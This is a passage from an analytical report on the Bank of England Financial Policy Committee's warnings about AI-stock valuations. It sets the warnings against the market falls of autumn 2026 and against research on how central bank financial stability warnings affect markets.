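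The reforms are easier to justify as a way to make capital more usable in a crisis. Banks often hold more capital than the rules require because they fear how regulators or investors will react if they use their buffers. If the FPC can formally reduce a buffer, banks have less reason to cut lending to protect it. Bailey would like to replace the various buffers with a single one that regulators can release, but that needs international agreement.

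Bailey, Blyth and Kroszner argued that market rules would work better for hedge funds than the leverage ratio. Blyth and Kroszner pointed to haircuts on repo loans, which directly limit a fund's borrowing.

However, the haircuts the Bank has been discussing would apply to gilt repo, while the FPC's September finding was about loans and derivatives linked to shares. Even if the Bank introduces those haircuts before it loosens the leverage ratio, they will not limit how much a hedge fund can borrow to buy chip shares. That will still depend on how much margin the fund's banks demand and how closely supervisors watch those banks.

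## Did the market falls of October to December 2026 bear out the warning?

The warning mostly came true on share prices. American technology shares fell further in the autumn than in July, and on 4 December both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite closed below their July lows. But the committee was more worried that several risks would occur together, and by early December that had not happened.

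### The first two days

Wall Street barely reacted when the Bank published the record on 30 September. The S&P 500 fell 0.3% that day and the Nasdaq Composite rose 0.2%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/30/2026* (2026). Both indices edged up the next day, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen leicht im Plus* (2026). *Trading Day* (Culp, 2026), a Reuters review of 30 September, covered inflation, economic growth, oil and bond yields but did not mention the Bank.

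Shares fell more in London, where the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, lost 1.7% on 1 October, its biggest daily drop since May, and bank shares fell 4.2%, according to the Thai news service RYT9. The warning was not clearly the cause, because bond yields were rising around the world and one analyst pointed to worries about Britain's public finances before a budget. The yield on thirty-year gilts reached 5.94%, the highest since 1998.

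The quiet reaction in New York is weak evidence about whether the warning was right, because the committee had been saying similar things for a year and the record contained few surprises for investors.

### From the October record to 4 December

The Nasdaq Composite set a record on 6 October, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). It fell 1.9% on 14 October after a report that inflation had accelerated, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). It fell another 2.6% on 22 October as AI shares pulled down markets around the world, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

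The worst day was 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and closed at 24,315, which was 11.9% below its record. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest daily loss since President Trump's tariff announcement in April 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3%, about five weeks after its market value had reached a record of about $5.7 trillion, and its rival AMD fell 17.3%.

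Prices swung widely for the rest of the month. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week before the Bank's November report, then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 was down more than 4% during trading (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). 24/7 Wall St. calculated in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that the PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

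On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297 and the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The Nasdaq was then 12.4% below its October record. Chip shares fell 6.4% that day.

### The reasons investors gave

Investors mainly blamed politics for the fall on 5 November. They feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres, which had become unpopular with many local communities. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028.

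The timing partly fits the warning. On 4 November, the day after the election, technology shares fell while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3%, which suggests that investors were worried about technology in particular. But the Dow lost 3.4% on 5 November, and the election result cannot easily explain both moves.

Investors were already worried about financing, because higher interest rates had made it harder for neoclouds to raise money. Reuters reported that shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value since 6 October. Investors also doubted whether spending on AI would earn enough.

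New evidence for that doubt came on 4 December. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), a Chinese market report. Nvidia also confirmed that it would file its quarterly accounts late because it had found a serious weakness in its financial controls, and its shares fell almost 8%. The delay was specific to Nvidia and had little to do with demand for AI.

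Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, rose more than 4% to a record on the same day. This roughly fits Bailey's argument about winners and losers, although suppliers to the whole industry also lost value.

In the record of its October 2025 meeting, the Bank of England listed slow adoption, stronger competition, and bottlenecks in power and other supplies among the things that could lower AI valuations. Limits on data centres are a similar bottleneck, and OpenAI's revenue is a sign of slow adoption or strong competition. The committee did not mention a political backlash. Bailey added a loss of public trust in AI to the dangers on 9 November, after the sell-off (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)).

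### Was it sharper than July's fall?

For the main American indices, the autumn fall was deeper.

| Index | July fall | Autumn fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | About 9% below its record on 29 July | 12.4% below its record on 4 December |
| S&P 500 | 3.9% below its record on 29 July | At least 6.4% below its record on 4 December |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | About 29% in 26 trading days | About 25% over October and November, then 6.4% on 4 December |

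The S&P 500 figure is a minimum because it uses the index's August level of 7,799, and the October record was higher. Some closes in late November may also have been lower than those of 4 December.

The autumn fall was larger than the fall that ended in July, mainly because shares had first climbed to new records. On 4 December the S&P 500 was only 0.3% below its July low, and the Nasdaq was 1% below its own.

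Whether the fall in chip shares bore out the warning depends on the date it is measured from. They lost a smaller percentage in October and November than between 22 June and 29 July. But on 5 November the PHLX chip index touched its lowest level in more than six months, which put it below its July low and more than 29% below its June record.

The autumn fall was also faster. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 11.9% in 22 trading days, an average of more than 0.5% a day, while the Nasdaq 100 lost about 0.3% a day in June and July. Almost half of the autumn drop came on 5 November. Chip shares lost as much as 11.2% during that day, nearly their total loss for the first two trading days of July.

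The November selling was also broader than that of early July, when the Dow set a record while chip shares were falling. On 5 November, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment for data centres, lost 7.5%. The selling on 4 December was narrower, and the Dow fell only 0.8%.

South Korea may be an exception, because the KOSPI lost almost 40% in June and July and only a very large autumn fall would have matched that.

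### Did the trouble spread?

Strain in credit markets was clearest among the weakest AI borrowers. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. CoreWeave depends on AI and borrows heavily, so its lenders had good reason to worry even if other companies' finances were sound.

The Bank of England judged in its November Financial Stability Report that vulnerabilities had amplified some market moves since July, partly because hedge funds were reducing their borrowing. But it found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. These findings suggest that there was no general jump in borrowing costs like the one in the Bank's crash scenario.

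Government bonds helped investors a little on the worst day, 5 November. The ten-year American yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, which would have raised the price of a typical ten-year bond by about 0.5%. The committee had feared the opposite, but the gain was small compared with the 4.4% loss on shares.

Yields stayed high for the rest of the autumn. Duprey (2026) reported in *Nasdaq Composite Today* that Treasury yields were above 5% on 4 December. The Bank attributed high yields in Britain mainly to energy prices and steady growth. High yields probably hurt AI shares, but there is little evidence that falling AI shares raised yields.

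Growth data don't yet show much about whether the fall hurt the economy. In November the Bank described global growth as resilient, partly because of AI investment, but most of the figures available by then covered the months before the fall. The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. But unemployment fell to 4%, consumer confidence improved in December, and one month's job figures are often misleading. Any drop in spending may also come later, since shareholders usually take months to cut back after a loss.

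The Bank's reassuring judgement has two weaknesses. The Bank's July report used data that ended 12 days before publication. If the November report did the same, it covered the fall of 5 November but missed the $4 trillion loss in the following fortnight. The autumn was also a fairly mild test, since the S&P 500 lost much less than the 45% fall in the crash scenario.

The committee was also assessing its own warning. This conflict of interest would be more worrying if the committee had reported widespread contagion, because that finding would have made the warning look better.

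### What can an undated warning be held to?

The committee gave no date or probability, so a fall ten weeks later cannot prove its warning right. Since 1980, the largest drop in the S&P 500 within a calendar year has averaged about 14%, so a warning of a correction will usually be followed by one before long.

One case adds little evidence about whether the committee was well informed. Suppose the Nasdaq has a 15% chance of falling by at least 10% in any ten-week period, but a 30% chance when a well-informed committee says the risk is high. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the committee was well informed should raise that to 67% after the fall. Without such a fall, they should have lowered it only to 45%.

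The committee had also issued some form of this warning in every quarter since October 2025. Any fall since then would have followed a recent warning, so the committee deserves little credit for the timing of its September record.

A fairer test of the warning is whether the falls unfolded as the committee described. It said leverage could make price moves worse, and the November report found that hedge funds' selling had done so. The committee also said stress could spread to other markets, which had happened only to a limited extent. Its claim that linked risks had become more likely to occur together is harder to judge from a single autumn.

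### After the warning of October 2025

The Bank of England published its first warning in this series on 8 October 2025, when the S&P 500 closed at 6,754 and the Nasdaq at 23,043. Shares fell sharply two days later, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, but both indices reached new records before the end of the month. AI shares fell again in November 2025, and the Nasdaq lost almost 8% from its peak before recovering.

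By 30 September 2026, the S&P 500 had gained about 13% since the warning and the Nasdaq about 17%. After the fall of 4 December, they were still up 8% and 5%. An investor who sold everything in October 2025 and kept the money in a savings account would have avoided a rough year but done slightly worse than someone who held a Nasdaq fund.

The committee was not giving investment advice, and it noted "both downside and upside risks" to valuations in its October record. It also named several dangers other than AI shares, and some of those occurred.

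| Danger named in October 2025 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A sharp fall in AI shares | Chip shares fell 29% in June and July, and the Nasdaq was 12% below its record in December |
| Heavy borrowing and weak lending standards, after two defaults in the American car industry | Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender, defaulted amid allegations of fraud |
| Pressure on government debt, with political deadlock in France and Japan | Yields rose in both countries, and hedge funds' selling added to the rise in France |
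| Conflicts that could disrupt energy supplies | War in the Middle East pushed oil to around $100 a barrel |
| A loss of confidence in the Federal Reserve | American yields rose, but investors mostly pointed to inflation, energy and government debt |

The mortgage lender is probably the best of these examples. The committee had described the weaknesses in some detail, and a similar failure followed in Britain within five months. The others are less impressive, because many forecasters were worried about the Middle East and French politics in 2025, and a committee that lists enough dangers will be right about some of them.

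An earlier case shows how long a warning can take to come true. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 was then at 744. It doubled by March 2000, and at its low in October 2002 it was still at 777. The Nasdaq, which contained more internet companies, fell below its 1996 level, so judged by the 2002 lows, Greenspan was right about the Nasdaq but wrong about the S&P 500.

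The FPC has also spotted a weakness without preventing the crisis that followed. In 2018 it gave an accurate and specific warning about the leverage of liability-driven investment funds, but this did not lead to enough protection, and those funds had to sell gilts in the crisis of September 2022.

### Studies of central bank warnings

Researchers can learn more by comparing many warnings. *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014) studied how stock markets reacted to more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks over 14 years. It used software to measure how optimistic each text was, then compared the share returns that followed with normal returns.

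One study found that financial stability reports tended to move share prices in the direction of their tone, by more than 1% on average over the following month, and to make markets less volatile. Speeches and interviews had little effect in calm times but a substantial effect during the financial crisis. The weak response to Bailey's BBC interview fits this pattern. The study did not cover the records the FPC publishes between its main reports, and a change of about 1% would be too small to detect among the market swings of October 2026.

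A market reaction to a central bank's warning doesn't show that the warning was right. Investors might sell because the warning contains new information, or because they expect other investors to sell.

Correa, Garud, Londono and colleagues (2021) tested prediction more directly in *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports*. They built a dictionary of words that are positive or negative in financial stability reports, because ordinary dictionaries misclassify some financial terms. They scored each report by subtracting its positive words from its negative ones and dividing by its total word count. A report of 20,000 words with 900 negative and 500 positive words would score 2%.

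They did this for 30 countries from 2005 to 2017 and found that the tone of reports tended to worsen before banking crises. Tone also helped explain later changes in credit and asset prices. This is better evidence for central bank warnings than any single case, but most banking crises in those years were part of the 2007–2009 global crisis, so the 30 countries provide far fewer than 30 independent tests.

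The study was also about banking crises, whereas shares fell in the autumn of 2026 without a banking crisis. The study supports the FPC's general concern about linked risks more than its specific view of AI valuations.

Warnings can also prevent what they describe, which makes successful ones look wrong. *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications* (Londono, Claessens and Correa, 2021) compares 24 central banks and finds that warnings did more to limit a deterioration in financial conditions when the central bank belonged to a committee with other authorities. These central banks also used calmer language when conditions worsened, perhaps because they could take action as well as issue warnings.

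The FPC is a committee of this kind, but its powers do not cover American technology companies, so the finding may not apply to a warning about AI valuations.
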